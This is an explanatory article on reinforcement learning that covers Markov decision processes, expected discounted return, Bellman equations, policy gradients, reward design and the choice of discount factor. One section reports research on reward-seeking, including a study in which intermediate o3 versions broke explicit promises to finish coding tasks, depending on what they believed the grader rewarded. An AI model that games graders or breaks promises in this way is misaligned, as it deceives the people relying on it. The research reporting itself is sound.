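# The expected discounted return in reinforcement learning, and why reward functions are hard to design by trial and error

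## What a reinforcement learning problem consists of

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to act. The program, called the agent, takes a series of actions in its surroundings, called the environment, and after each action it receives a number, called the reward. Unlike in supervised learning, where training examples come with the right answer, the agent has only the rewards to learn from. The reward for a good move may arrive long after the move, and the agent's own choices determine what data it gets next. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to train programs that play Atari games and Go, to control robots, and more recently to train language models.

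The goal of training is to maximise the expected discounted return, which is the total of all future rewards, averaged over everything that may happen, with later rewards counting for less. Someone therefore has to write a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each step. It is harder than it looks to write one so that the behaviour with the highest expected discounted return is also the behaviour they wanted.

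### Once round the loop

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the third chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, describes a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. The robot can already navigate, spot cans and pick them up. It has to learn which higher-level action to choose, based on whether its battery is high or low. It can search for cans, stand still and wait for someone to bring one or, when its battery is low, return to its base to recharge.

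Suppose the battery is high and the agent picks "search". A few minutes later the robot has found two cans, which earns a reward of 2, and the battery has dropped to low. This completes one turn of the loop, which consists of a state, an action, a reward and a new state. The agent must then choose again. If it keeps searching, it may find more cans, or the battery may run flat, in which case someone has to rescue the robot and the reward is −3.

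Sutton and Barto count everything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment. For a robot, this includes its own battery, wheels and gripper. It also includes the calculation of the reward, even if this happens inside the robot. The reward defines the task, so an agent that could set its reward to any value would have no task to solve.

### The Markov decision process

A Markov decision process is the mathematical form of this loop. It has six parts:

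- a set of states, here {high, low};
- a set of actions, which may differ from state to state;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a start distribution p₀, which gives the chance of beginning in each state;
- a reward function R, which assigns a number to each step;
- a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which sets how much less a delayed reward counts.

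Sutton and Barto specify every transition and reward for the can collector. α is the probability that a search begun on a high battery leaves it high, and β is the probability that a search begun on a low battery does not drain it completely. The average number of cans collected per step is r_search when searching and r_wait when waiting, where r_search is larger than r_wait.

| State | Action | Next state | Probability | Average reward |
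|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | search | high | α | r_search |
| high | search | low | 1 − α | r_search |
| high | wait | high | 1 | r_wait |
| low | search | low | β | r_search |
| low | search | high (after a rescue) | 1 − β | −3 |
| low | wait | low | 1 | r_wait |
| low | recharge | high | 1 | 0 |

A start distribution (say, the robot begins each day with a full battery) and a value for γ complete the problem. Most real problems are too big for a table like this. For a robot arm that picks things up and puts them down, the state might be the latest angles and speeds of all the joints, and an action might be a set of voltages, one for each motor. The reward is always a single number, however complex the states and actions are.

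The Markov property requires that, once the present state and action are known, the earlier history adds nothing to the prediction of the next state and reward. Suppose a battery that has been low for an hour is more likely to die during a search than one that dropped to low a minute ago. The states {high, low} are then inadequate because they don't distinguish between these two situations. The designer can fix this by adding information to the state, such as the actual voltage or the time since the last charge. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes a robot whose state is a single camera image. The robot can be moving at different speeds in two identical images, so the same action can have different results, and the designer has to add a speed estimate, a few recent images or some form of memory.

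The reward function must meet the same requirement, which is easier to overlook there. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview, gives the example of an agent in the video game Minecraft instructed to shear a sheep and get its wool. It can be hard to tell from one frame, or even two in a row, whether the agent has done it. MineDojo, a Minecraft simulator for training agents, addresses this with a reward model that scores a sequence of recent frames against the text of the instruction.

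### Policies, trajectories and episodes

A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions. For each state s, it assigns a probability π(a | s) to each action a. The policy "search when the battery is high, recharge when it is low" uses only probabilities of 0 and 1. Under another policy, the agent might recharge with probability 0.7 and search with probability 0.3 when the battery is low.

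A trajectory, written τ, is the full record of one run of a policy: τ = (s₀, a₀, r₀, s₁, a₁, r₁, …). Books differ on whether the reward for the first action has the number 0 or the number 1. This is Murphy's numbering, which starts from 0. With the search-then-recharge policy and a full battery at the start, one possible trajectory is: high, search, 2 cans; high, search, 1 can; low, recharge, nothing; high. The battery takes this path with probability α × (1 − α) × 1. In general, the probability of a path through the states and actions is

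p₀(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

with one factor from the policy and one from the environment for every step. If the rewards are themselves random, as the number of cans is, each step brings in a further factor for the reward. A policy therefore has no single result. The same robot with the same policy may bring in nine cans on Monday and four on Tuesday, and any fair comparison of two policies has to be a comparison of averages.

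Some tasks, such as a game of chess, a trip through a maze or a drive to the airport, have a natural end. These are episodic tasks, and one run from start to finish is an episode. Tasks with no natural end, like the can collector's, are continuing tasks. In these tasks, the plain sum of rewards can grow without limit, which is one reason for discounting. To cover both kinds with one set of formulas, Sutton and Barto treat the end of an episode as a state that leads only to itself and gives zero reward.

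Whether a task is episodic or continuing is partly the designer's decision. Sutton and Barto give two versions of a classic exercise in which the agent pushes a cart back and forth to keep a pole hinged to it upright. In the episodic version, each attempt is an episode and the reward is +1 for every step on which the pole has not fallen, so the total is the number of steps it stayed up. In the continuing version, someone stands the pole up again after each fall. The reward is −1 for a fall and 0 at all other times, and because of discounting, a late fall lowers the return less than an early one. In both versions the agent maximises its return by keeping the pole up as long as possible, even though the rewards differ at almost every step.

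The −1 for a fall is a sparse reward, one that is non-zero only at rare events. In chess, the usual example, the reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every position along the way. A dense reward gives feedback on most steps, as when researchers train a robot to walk by rewarding it at each moment in proportion to its forward speed. With a sparse reward, as Murphy notes, the agent has to reach the rare event by chance before it can learn anything. But a reward that is non-zero on almost every step can also be uninformative. In the pole task, the agent gets +1 per step whatever it does, so the reward doesn't help it tell which pushes were good until the pole falls.

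### What happens in a training run

A training run begins with a reward function, which stays fixed throughout, and a policy, now usually a neural network, that acts more or less at random. The learning algorithm lets the policy act, records the trajectories, and estimates from them which actions, in which states, led to more reward afterwards. It then adjusts the policy to make those actions more likely, and repeats the process with new trajectories from the new policy. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes most such algorithms as a loop of two steps, evaluating policies and improving them. In the can collector's case, each search that ends in a rescue lowers the estimate for searching on a low battery, and if rescues are frequent enough the policy shifts towards recharging. The algorithm normally has no access to a table like the one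 above and must learn from samples alone. It also has to keep trying actions that look second-best, because its early estimates are poor and it can correct them only with new data. A run takes from thousands of steps for a toy problem to billions for a hard one, and produces one trained policy.

### Intention, task metric and reward

The designer's goal, the measure of whether a trained policy achieves it, and the numerical reward the algorithm receives at each step are separate things. They are easy to confuse because they nearly coincide in games. For example, someone who wants a strong chess program can judge it by its share of wins and reward it with +1 for a win.

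Driving is a more representative example. According to Knox and colleagues, a good drive depends on progress to the destination, time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' comfort, and effects on everyone outside the car. The reward function has to combine all of these factors into one number, even though passengers, manufacturers, regulators and pedestrians will weigh them differently.

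Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, describe how to turn such wishes into a reward function. The designer writes down everything that comes to mind ("avoid traffic", "avoid tolls", "drive smoothly") and asks why each item matters, until only basic objectives remain: less time, less cost, fewer collisions, less discomfort. The designer then looks for a way to measure each objective. Time is measured as the length of the trip in seconds, cost in dollars, and discomfort by a satisfaction score from the passenger. For collisions, Shi and Knox suggest peak acceleration or jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes. Finally, the designer chooses which of these quantities to put into the reward and how to weight them.

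Something can be lost at every stage. Peak acceleration is high in a crash, but also in an emergency stop that prevents one. A passenger satisfaction score may be fine for judging the finished product but useless in a simulator with no passengers. When a measure can't be observed during training, Shi and Knox advise replacing it with one of its causes that can be observed. The reward then deliberately differs from the task metric.

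*RDA* (2026), a paper on automating reward design, puts the distinction in symbols. An instruction I states what the designer wants, and a score function S rates how well a policy's behaviour fits I. A learning algorithm L takes an environment E and a reward function R and returns a policy, L(E, R). Reward design is the search for the R that maximizes S(L(E, R), I). This search contains another, in which the algorithm looks for the policy that collects the most reward under R. The algorithm does not use S in its search, and the designer cannot compute the score without a trained policy.

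*MLREF* (2026) uses nearly the same set-up but calls the score a "fitness function". It concludes that the reward function entirely determines what the agent learns, because nothing else in the training objective is specific to the task. This is slightly overstated, since by the paper's own definition the trained policy also depends on the algorithm and the environment, so a different algorithm may produce different behaviour from the same reward. Still, the reward function is the only part of the training objective that reflects what the designer wants.

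Knox and colleagues recommend that, where possible, the total reward over a trajectory should match the task metric, the main measure by which people will judge the trained policy. In driving, such a reward is sparse and hard to learn from, because much of what makes a drive good or bad becomes clear only at its end, perhaps an hour after the turn that mattered.

Sutton and Barto's reward hypothesis states that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. Murphy remarks that whether this is true depends on what one means by goals and purposes. If it is true, a suitable reward function exists for any goal, but the hypothesis does not provide a way to find it.

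Textbooks mostly take the reward function as given, but in practice someone has to write it. Knox and colleagues found that Sutton and Barto's book has four paragraphs on designing a reward when no performance metric is known in advance. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) points out that the people who know a task best usually lack the training in reinforcement learning to express it as a reward function. Checking whether a finished reward function captures the task is also hard. According to Shi and Knox, even experienced practitioners commonly arrive at their reward functions by trial and error.

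## How the expected discounted return is defined and computed

The training algorithm has to turn the outputs of any reward function into one score for each policy. That score is the expected discounted return, J(π). A very small problem shows how to calculate it.

An agent starts at a fork. If it takes the short route, it receives a reward of 1 at once and the episode ends. If it takes the long route, it receives 0 at the fork and 0 at each of the next two stops. At the third stop it receives 5 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, and the episode ends. The agent has a choice only at the fork, so the probability x of taking the long route fully describes its policy.

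### From trajectories to one number

In compact form, with ∏ standing for a product over all steps t, the probability of a trajectory is

P(τ | π) = p₀(s₀) × ∏ π(a_t | s_t) P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)

The agent always starts at the fork, so p₀ contributes a factor of 1. The policy contributes x or 1 − x, and the environment contributes 0.8 or 0.2 at the last stop. Only three trajectories are possible:

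| Trajectory | Probability | Discounted return | Return at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| short route: 1 | 1 − x | 1 | 1 |
| long route, prize: 0, 0, 0, 5 | 0.8x | 5γ³ | 3.645 |
| long route, no prize: 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.2x | 0 | 0 |

The start state, the policy's choice of action and the environment's response can all be random. The agent controls only the π factors. Its policy determines how often it reaches the last stop but cannot raise the 0.8 there.

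The third column of the table is the discounted return, the sum of a trajectory's rewards with the reward of step t multiplied by γ^t:

G(τ) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σ γ^t r_t

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) compares this to what economists call the present discounted value of a stream of payoffs. The return is still a random quantity, because the trajectory is. Averaging it over all the trajectories the policy can produce gives the objective:

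J(π) = E[G(τ)] = Σ P(τ | π) G(τ)

where the last sum runs over trajectories. At the fork this comes to (1 − x) × 1 + x × 4γ³, since 0.8 × 5γ³ = 4γ³. With γ = 0.9, the long route is worth 4 × 0.729 = 2.916 and the short one 1, so the best policy always goes long. The two are equal when γ³ = 1/4, which is at γ ≈ 0.63. Below that, the best policy always takes the short route, although nothing about the routes or the rewards has changed.

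*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes the return G as expressing preferences between individual trajectories, and the expected return J as expressing preferences between probability distributions over trajectories. A policy produces such a distribution, so J can rank policies. J does not depend on how widely the returns are spread. The long route would be worth 4γ³ whether the last stop gave a reward of 4 for certain or 400 with probability 0.01. A designer who prefers the certain 4 has to express that in the rewards or choose a different objective.

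### Why the sum stays finite

In a task that never ends, J makes sense only if the infinite sum does. Suppose no reward is larger than R_max in absolute value. Then the return can't exceed

R_max + γR_max + γ²R_max + … = R_max × (1 + γ + γ² + …)

If S is the sum in brackets, multiplying it by γ shifts every term one place along and removes the leading 1, so γS = S − 1 and S = 1/(1 − γ). The return is therefore at most R_max/(1 − γ). In an exercise Bista sets, an agent receives a reward of 1 on every step forever, and its return is exactly 10 when γ = 0.9. With γ = 0.99, it would be 100.

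The bound is often far above any return an agent can achieve. At the fork, R_max is 5, so the bound at γ = 0.9 is 50, while the best possible return is 3.645. The bound assumes the top reward on every step, but an agent at the fork receives it at most once. The argument also requires γ to be less than 1. When γ = 1, the sum is guaranteed to be finite only if every episode ends within some fixed number of steps. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* treats the reward function as uncertain, so it also assumes that the expected size of the largest reward is finite.

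### Estimating J from samples

Adding up every trajectory works for the fork but not for much else. Twenty steps with two actions each already allow more than a million sequences of actions, before counting anything random in the environment. The practical alternative is to run the policy N times and average the returns:

J(π) ≈ (G(τ₁) + G(τ₂) + … + G(τ_N)) / N

This works because each trajectory appears with probability P(τ | π). More probable trajectories appear more often, so the plain average gives them the right weights without requiring knowledge of the transition probabilities.

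The typical error is proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of runs. For the policy that always goes long, the return is either 3.645 or 0, with a standard deviation of about 1.46, so the typical error is about 0.46 after ten runs and 0.05 after a thousand. Ten runs would usually be enough to tell that the long route beats the short one at γ = 0.9, but they would be nearly useless at γ = 0.65, where the long route is worth only 1.10.

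The samples have to come from the policy being evaluated. If the policy changes, the old trajectories are still real experience, but their proportions differ from those the new policy would produce. Off-policy methods try to learn about one policy from another's data, for example by reweighting it, but they can't learn much about actions that the old policy never took.

A simulator can easily generate fresh samples. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* contrasts this with a pricing project at the online retailer Tmall, which had no accurate simulator. The team trained first on past decisions by pricing specialists, evaluated the resulting policy on held-out transactions, and then ran it on live traffic for 15 to 30 days at a time.

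### The Bellman recursion

The return has a structure that makes it possible to calculate J without listing trajectories. Write G_t for the return counted from step t onwards, with the reward at step t undiscounted. Then

G_t = r_t + γG_{t+1}

because everything after the first reward is just the next step's return, delayed by one step. Taking averages turns this into a relation between value functions. V^π(s) is the expected return from state s under policy π, and Q^π(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards. They satisfy

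Q^π(s, a) = E[r_t + γV^π(s_{t+1}) | s_t = s, a_t = a]

V^π(s) = Σ π(a | s) Q^π(s, a)

where the sum in the second line runs over actions. These are the Bellman equations, after the mathematician Richard Bellman. J is the average of V^π over the possible start states.

On the long route, the calculation starts at the prize and works backwards. The last stop is worth 0.8 × 5 = 4, and each earlier stop is worth γ times the next, because the rewards in between are zero.

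| Quantity | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| V at the third stop | 4 | 4 |
| V at the second stop | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| V at the first stop | 3.24 | 1.44 |
| Q for "long" at the fork | 2.916 | 0.864 |
| Q for "short" at the fork | 1 | 1 |

A policy that tosses a fair coin at the fork has V = (2.916 + 1)/2 = 1.958 there when γ = 0.9. To find the best policy, one replaces the average over actions with a maximum:

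V*(s) = max over a of E[r_t + γV*(s_{t+1}) | s_t = s, a_t = a]

At the fork, V* is the larger of 2.916 and 1.

The recursion is more useful when the agent can return to a state it has already visited. Take the can-collecting robot again, with the policy "search when the battery is high, recharge when it is low". Suppose a search brings in 2 cans on average and leaves a high battery high with probability 0.8. The robot may run forever, so it has infinitely many possible trajectories, but there are only two equations to solve:

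V(high) = 2 + γ × [0.8 × V(high) + 0.2 × V(low)]

V(low) = 0 + γ × V(high)

With γ = 0.9, the solution is V(high) ≈ 16.9 and V(low) ≈ 15.3. The robot's expected return is about 1.7 discounted cans lower when it starts with a low battery.

A learning algorithm that has only samples can still use the recursion. It observes one step, computes r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) from its current estimate of V, and moves its estimate of V(s_t) a little towards the result. Researchers call this bootstrapping because it updates one estimate using another. An agent can learn this way before an episode ends, whereas averaging complete returns requires waiting until the end. But an error in one state's estimate spreads to the estimates for the states that lead to it.

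### Climbing J with the policy gradient

Another family of algorithms adjusts the policy directly. These algorithms represent the policy as a function with adjustable parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network. They require the gradient of J, written ∇J, which describes how J changes when θ changes slightly.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) derives it in five steps, for undiscounted rewards; the discounted case works the same way. J is a sum of P(τ | θ) G(τ) over trajectories, and θ affects only the probabilities. So

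∇J = Σ ∇P(τ | θ) G(τ)

This isn't yet something one can estimate by averaging samples, because the terms no longer have the trajectory's probability as their weight. A rule of calculus, ∇P = P × ∇log P, puts it back:

∇J = E[G(τ) ∇log P(τ | θ)]

The logarithm also turns the long product for P(τ | θ) into a sum of logs, one for the start state, one for each action and one for each transition. The start state and the transitions don't depend on θ, so their gradients are zero. What remains is

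∇J = E[G(τ) × Σ ∇log π_θ(a_t | s_t)]

where the sum runs over the steps of the trajectory. The unknown transition probabilities have dropped out. The algorithm runs the policy, and for each trajectory it makes the actions taken more likely, in proportion to the return that followed.

For the fork, let x = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), so that a larger θ makes the long route more likely. The gradient of log π is then 1 − x for "long" and −x for "short". Starting from a fair coin toss, with γ = 0.9, the three trajectories contribute as follows:

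| Trajectory | Probability | Return | ∇log π | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| short route | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| long route, prize | 0.4 | 3.645 | +0.5 | +0.729 |
| long route, no prize | 0.1 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 |

The total is +0.479, so the algorithm increases θ and the long route becomes more likely. At γ = 0.6 the same sum is −0.034, so θ falls. A single run on the short route always lowers θ, even at γ = 0.9 where the short route is the worse choice, because the run earned a positive return and the formula reinforces it. Averaging over many runs is therefore needed to find the right direction for θ.

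The gradient here is x(1 − x)(4γ³ − 1), so the method can stall when x is close to 0. If the policy takes the long route only 1% of the time, the gradient is about 25 times smaller than if it takes it half the time, although the long route is just as good as before. In larger problems, following the gradient can also lead to a policy that no small change improves but that is still far from the best one.

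Most algorithms refine the formula by weighting each action only with the rewards from its own step onwards, because an action can't affect rewards the agent has already received. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gets this backwards when it says that future rewards don't depend on past actions. At the fork, the prize depends entirely on an action three steps earlier. *On the "Causality" Step in Policy Gradient Derivations* (2026) shows the correct reason by splitting J into one expected reward per step before taking any gradient. The expected reward at step t depends only on the trajectory up to that step, so later actions never enter its gradient. The usual derivation starts from the full return and removes the earlier rewards afterwards. Those terms average to zero, so removing them leaves the average of the estimate unchanged and usually makes it less noisy.

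The reward enters all these formulas only as a number. As *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes, neither the reward function nor the environment has to be differentiable. The algorithm does need a policy that is differentiable in its parameters and that it can evaluate at the sampled states and actions. A designer can therefore write the reward as ordinary program code with if-statements, or have a person or another model assign it. But the update uses only the rewards along trajectories that the policy produced, which is why sparse rewards are hard to learn from.

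The same scheme applies to language models, where the state is the text so far and the actions are tokens, the words or pieces of words that the model generates. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training models with human preferences, explains that this kind of training works on whole responses, while ordinary fine-tuning works token by token. If the only reward is a score at the end and γ = 1, every token in the response receives the same weight, whether or not it affected the score.

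### J as a weighted average of rewards

The definition of J adds up rewards along each trajectory and then averages over trajectories. One can also do it in the other order, by first working out how much time the policy spends in each state and then averaging the reward over states and actions. Define the discounted visitation distribution as

d^π(s) = (1 − γ) × Σ γ^t P(s_t = s)

where P(s_t = s) is the probability of being in state s at step t. The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1. As Zhang and Ross (2021), in *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion*, write it, the objective is then

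J(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × E[r(s, a)], with s drawn from d^π and a from π

In the occupancy form, with γ = 0.9 and the policy that always goes long, the fork has weight 0.1 and the three stops have weights 0.09, 0.081 and 0.0729. The remaining 0.6561 is on the end state, where the agent stays forever at zero reward. Only the third stop gives a reward, with an expected value of 4, so the average reward is 0.0729 × 4 = 0.2916. Multiplying by 1/(1 − γ) = 10 gives 2.916 again.

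The visitation weights depend on the policy, the environment and γ, but not on the reward function. For a fixed policy, J is therefore linear in the reward. Doubling every reward doubles J, and if the reward is a sum of two terms, J is the sum of what each term would give alone. Someone who knows the weights can rescore a policy under a new reward function by multiplying each new reward by its weight and adding the results. Successor features, a technique for reusing what an agent has learned, rely on this fact.

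The best policy changes only when a different route becomes more valuable. Suppose the designer varies only the prize at the end of the long route. At γ = 0.9, the long route is worth 0.5832 times the prize and the short route is worth 1, so the two are equal at a prize of about 1.71. Raising the prize from 5 to 50 multiplies the long route's value by ten, but the best policy is still to take the long route. Lowering the prize from 1.8 to 1.7 reduces that value by less than 0.06 but switches the best policy to the short route.

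A designer also cannot find the best policy for a reward by finding the best policy for each of its terms and combining them. Suppose one term gives three one-step options, A, B and C, rewards of 3, 0 and 2, and another term gives them 0, 3 and 2. A is best under the first term and B under the second, but C is best under the sum, with a total of 4 against 3 for each of the others. A designer who tests the terms one at a time would never see an agent choose C. Simple arithmetic is enough to find the best of three options, but with a neural network controlling a robot, someone normally has to train it on the combined reward to find out which behavior that reward favors.

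### Whose target is it?

J is the target of training in the sense that the algorithm changes the policy to raise it. Whether the trained agent itself pursues reward is a separate question. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argued that under policy-gradient training it generally won't, because reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can, the presses will mostly strengthen computations about trash, and the robot need not come to care about the button. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in the comments that once a system understands the world well enough, choosing the actions it expects to earn reward will tend to outperform trying to do the task, so training will tend to favour the first approach. According to an answer in the forum thread *When is reward ever the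 optimization target*, a simple training algorithm can produce a policy that tracks reward. For example, a network with memory, trained on a choice between two levers whose payoffs sometimes swap, can learn to switch levers after a few failures without further changes to its weights.

In a later essay, *2025-Era Reward Hacking Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner acknowledges that language models already know what reward is when reinforcement learning begins, which makes reward-seeking more likely than the original argument allowed. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for reward-seeking in intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 model, from a training run that included no safety training. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on invented documents implying that the automatic grader rewards finishing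 the task, and another on documents implying that it rewards honesty. A late version broke an explicit promise in order to complete a coding task 87% of the time after the first set of documents and 9% after the second. An earlier version did so 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. This favours Christiano's side of the argument, at least for language models, because the behaviour depended more on beliefs about the grader later in training. It doesn't show that the model valued reward for its own sake, because a model that wanted the grader's approval as a means to something else would behave the same way.

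## What the discount factor does, and whether it belongs to the task

When the rewards at the fork are fixed, γ determines which route is best, so a designer who writes a reward function has to choose γ as well. In practice, people often choose γ for reasons unrelated to the task, because it also affects how well the learning algorithm works.

### How far ahead the agent looks

The weights γ^t add up to 1/(1 − γ), so with discounting, a constant reward that continues forever is worth as much as the same reward received for 1/(1 − γ) steps without discounting. Researchers call 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon.

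| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Delay that halves a reward's weight (steps) | Weight of a reward 100 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | about 8 × 10⁻³¹ |
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 0.000027 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 0.90 |

Rewards beyond the horizon still count towards the return. When γ is close to 1, they carry about 37% of the total weight, and a large enough reward can matter at any distance. Even at γ = 0.9, a reward of 100,000 that is 100 steps away is worth 2.66 now, more than an immediate reward of 1.

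The horizon is also measured in steps, so its length in seconds depends on how often the agent acts. A robot that chooses an action 100 times a second with γ = 0.99 looks about one second ahead. If its engineers double the control rate, they have to raise γ to about 0.995 to keep the same one-second horizon. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) object in *EVAL*, a paper on learning without discounting, that γ usually has no connection to any physical timescale of the problem and that people just tune it or set it to 0.99.

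### Discounting as a chance of ending

Suppose rewards are undiscounted, but the process ends with probability 1 − γ after each step. The chance that it lasts until step t is γ^t, so the expected sum of rewards is Σ γ^t r_t, the same as the discounted return. The average number of steps before the end is 1/(1 − γ), which is also the effective horizon.

At the fork with γ = 0.9, an agent on the long route would survive as far as the last stop 72.9% of the time and then win the prize 80% of the time. Its expected reward is 0.729 × 0.8 × 5 = 2.916, as before, but the distribution is different. If the episode can really end early, the agent gets 5 about 58% of the time and otherwise nothing, whereas with discounting it has an 80% chance of a return of 3.645.

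If a machine has a 1% chance of breaking down permanently at each step, γ = 0.99 is a fact about the task. The chance of ending may also vary between states. White (2017), in *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore lets the discount depend on the transition. A discount of 0 on the transition from the goal back to the start marks the end of an episode without a separate end state.

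White's main example is a taxi that picks up a passenger and drives to a destination. Nearly every step carries a penalty of 1, and turns add a small extra penalty, which doubles with the passenger aboard. With a discount of 0 at the pickup, the agent ignored the turns it would need afterwards when planning its approach, and the total penalty for the trip was 8.0. With a discount of 0.1 at the pickup and 0.99 elsewhere, it approached from a better direction and the total fell to 7.7.

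### Why value estimates converge

The Bellman update replaces the estimate V(s) with the average of r + γV(s′), where r is the reward and s′ is the next state. If two estimates V and W differ by at most D in any state, then after one update for the same policy they differ by at most γD. This is because the rewards cancel, so the new gap in each state is γ times an average of the old gaps in the next states. When γ < 1, mathematicians call an update with this property a contraction.

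Let W be the true value function, which the update leaves unchanged. D is then the error in V, and each round of updates multiplies it by γ or less. There can also be only one solution, because the update would have to bring two different solutions closer together while leaving both unchanged. The argument also works for the version with a maximum over actions, since changing each action's value by at most γD can't change the largest value by more than γD.

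For the can-collecting robot with γ = 0.9, the true values are about 16.9 and 15.3. Starting from a guess of zero for both states, the largest error falls from 16.9 to 15.3 after one round of updates and to 13.5 after two. Cutting the error to 1% of its initial size takes at most 44 rounds at γ = 0.9, 459 at γ = 0.99 and about 4,600 at γ = 0.999. This guarantee no longer holds at γ = 1. In a task that never ends, if 10 were added to the value of every state, the updates would never remove it. In an episodic task, the values can still converge if the policy is certain to reach the end state, because that state's value is fixed at zero.

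Most real problems need an approximate value function instead of a table. White bounds the error for approximations that are linear in their parameters and trained with one-step updates on data from the policy itself. The error is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the smallest error that any function of that form could achieve. That factor is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999. This is a worst case, but neural networks have no comparable guarantee in general.

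### Part of the task or a tuning knob?

When γ is part of the task, it sets how much delay matters. A later reward may really be worth less, for example because money earns interest or equipment can fail. Some theorists also derive discounting from axioms about consistent preferences. A designer who discounts for one of these reasons should fix γ before training.

Choosing γ by feel is risky, because raising it does not always favour the option that looks better in the long run. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) describes a fork where the left branch gives a reward of 10 immediately and the right branch gives 0, then 50, then −50. The right branch has a discounted return of 50γ − 50γ², which is more than 10 only when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. At lower values the 50 is discounted too heavily, and at higher values the −50 cancels too much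 of it.

In many tasks delay does no harm and the designer wants only a high total reward. A lower γ can still produce a better policy by that measure. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (2015), Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues showed that when an agent plans with a model of the environment estimated from data, a shorter horizon (a lower γ) can produce a better plan than the true horizon. The reason is the same as for overfitting in statistics. A planner that looks further ahead can choose among more complicated policies, and some of these look good only because of errors in the estimated model.

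Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, found an exact form of this effect for algorithms that learn values by bootstrapping. Let γₑ be the discount factor that the task calls for and γ a lower one that the algorithm uses. The algorithm changes V(s) in proportion to r + γV(s′) − V(s). Multiplying this by γₑ/γ gives

(γₑ/γ) × [r + γV(s′) − V(s)] = (γₑ/γ)r + γₑV(s′) − V(s) − ((γₑ − γ)/γ)V(s)

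Without its last term, the right-hand side is an ordinary update with γₑ and slightly larger rewards. The last term pulls V(s) towards zero, just as a penalty on the square of V(s) would. With γₑ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, the rewards grow by 10% and the pull is 0.1 × V(s). Lowering γ therefore amounts to penalising large value estimates, a standard remedy for overfitting. States that are rare in the data receive little of this penalty, so it works less well when the data cover the states unevenly.

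Amit and colleagues then trained simulated robots on at most 200,000 steps of experience, with 20 seeds per setting, and scored the policies by their undiscounted total reward. With the full 200,000 steps, a γ of around 0.99 worked best. With less data, lower values were generally better. The pattern varied a lot between tasks, and they recommend searching over γ for each environment and amount of data, which requires at least one more training run for each value tried.

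A lower γ also reduces noise in the return, which is a sum of many random rewards, by shrinking the contribution of the later ones. Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2022), in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, tested this with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm that also trains a network to estimate values. They tried five discount factors from 0.95 to 1 on simulated robots. The best was always below 1, even though they scored the policies on undiscounted total reward.

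Zhang and colleagues concluded that noise was only part of the explanation, and that long-horizon values are also harder for a network to represent. When they gave the value network extra sampled next states to average over, which should have made its training targets less noisy, performance at γ = 1 dropped significantly in four of six tasks. Performance at γ = 0.99 held up much better. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a thesis, likewise reports that in deep reinforcement learning a γ below 1 is generally more stable, even when the objective has no discounting.

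This advice fails on some tasks. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025) trained agents to adjust a setting of an evolutionary search algorithm while it ran. On problems of size 100, a good policy needed about 150 steps, more than the 100-step horizon of the usual γ = 0.99. With DDQN, an algorithm that learns Q-values, raising γ from 0.99 to 1 on problems of size 200 cut the search's running time, relative to problem size, from 7.05 to 5.86, but made learning less stable. When they subtracted a constant from every reward, γ = 0.99 became the best setting. With the original reward, PPO did badly on the larger problems at every γ they tried.

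### The foraging experiments

Samiei and colleagues studied how the best γ depends on the layout of the rewards. Their agent moves around a grid and collects 40 items, each worth 1, in two clusters of 20. They varied the standard deviation of the clusters from 1 to 10 grid cells and tried ten values of γ: 0.5, 0.75, 0.875, 0.938, 0.969, 0.984, 0.992, 0.996, 0.998 and 1. Each value below 1 has about twice the effective horizon of the one before, from 2 steps at 0.5 to 512 at 0.998.

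After 9,900 episodes, with results averaged over ten seeds, the best γ was 0.938 for spreads of 1 to 5 and 0.969 for spreads of 6 to 10. The best horizon therefore rose from about 16 steps to about 32 as the items moved further apart. Larger discount factors also did better when each cluster had fewer items. In other tasks, the best horizons were 32 to 512 steps for reaching a single goal among lava cells and 128 steps for a four-room maze with a jackpot that disappears after a time limit.

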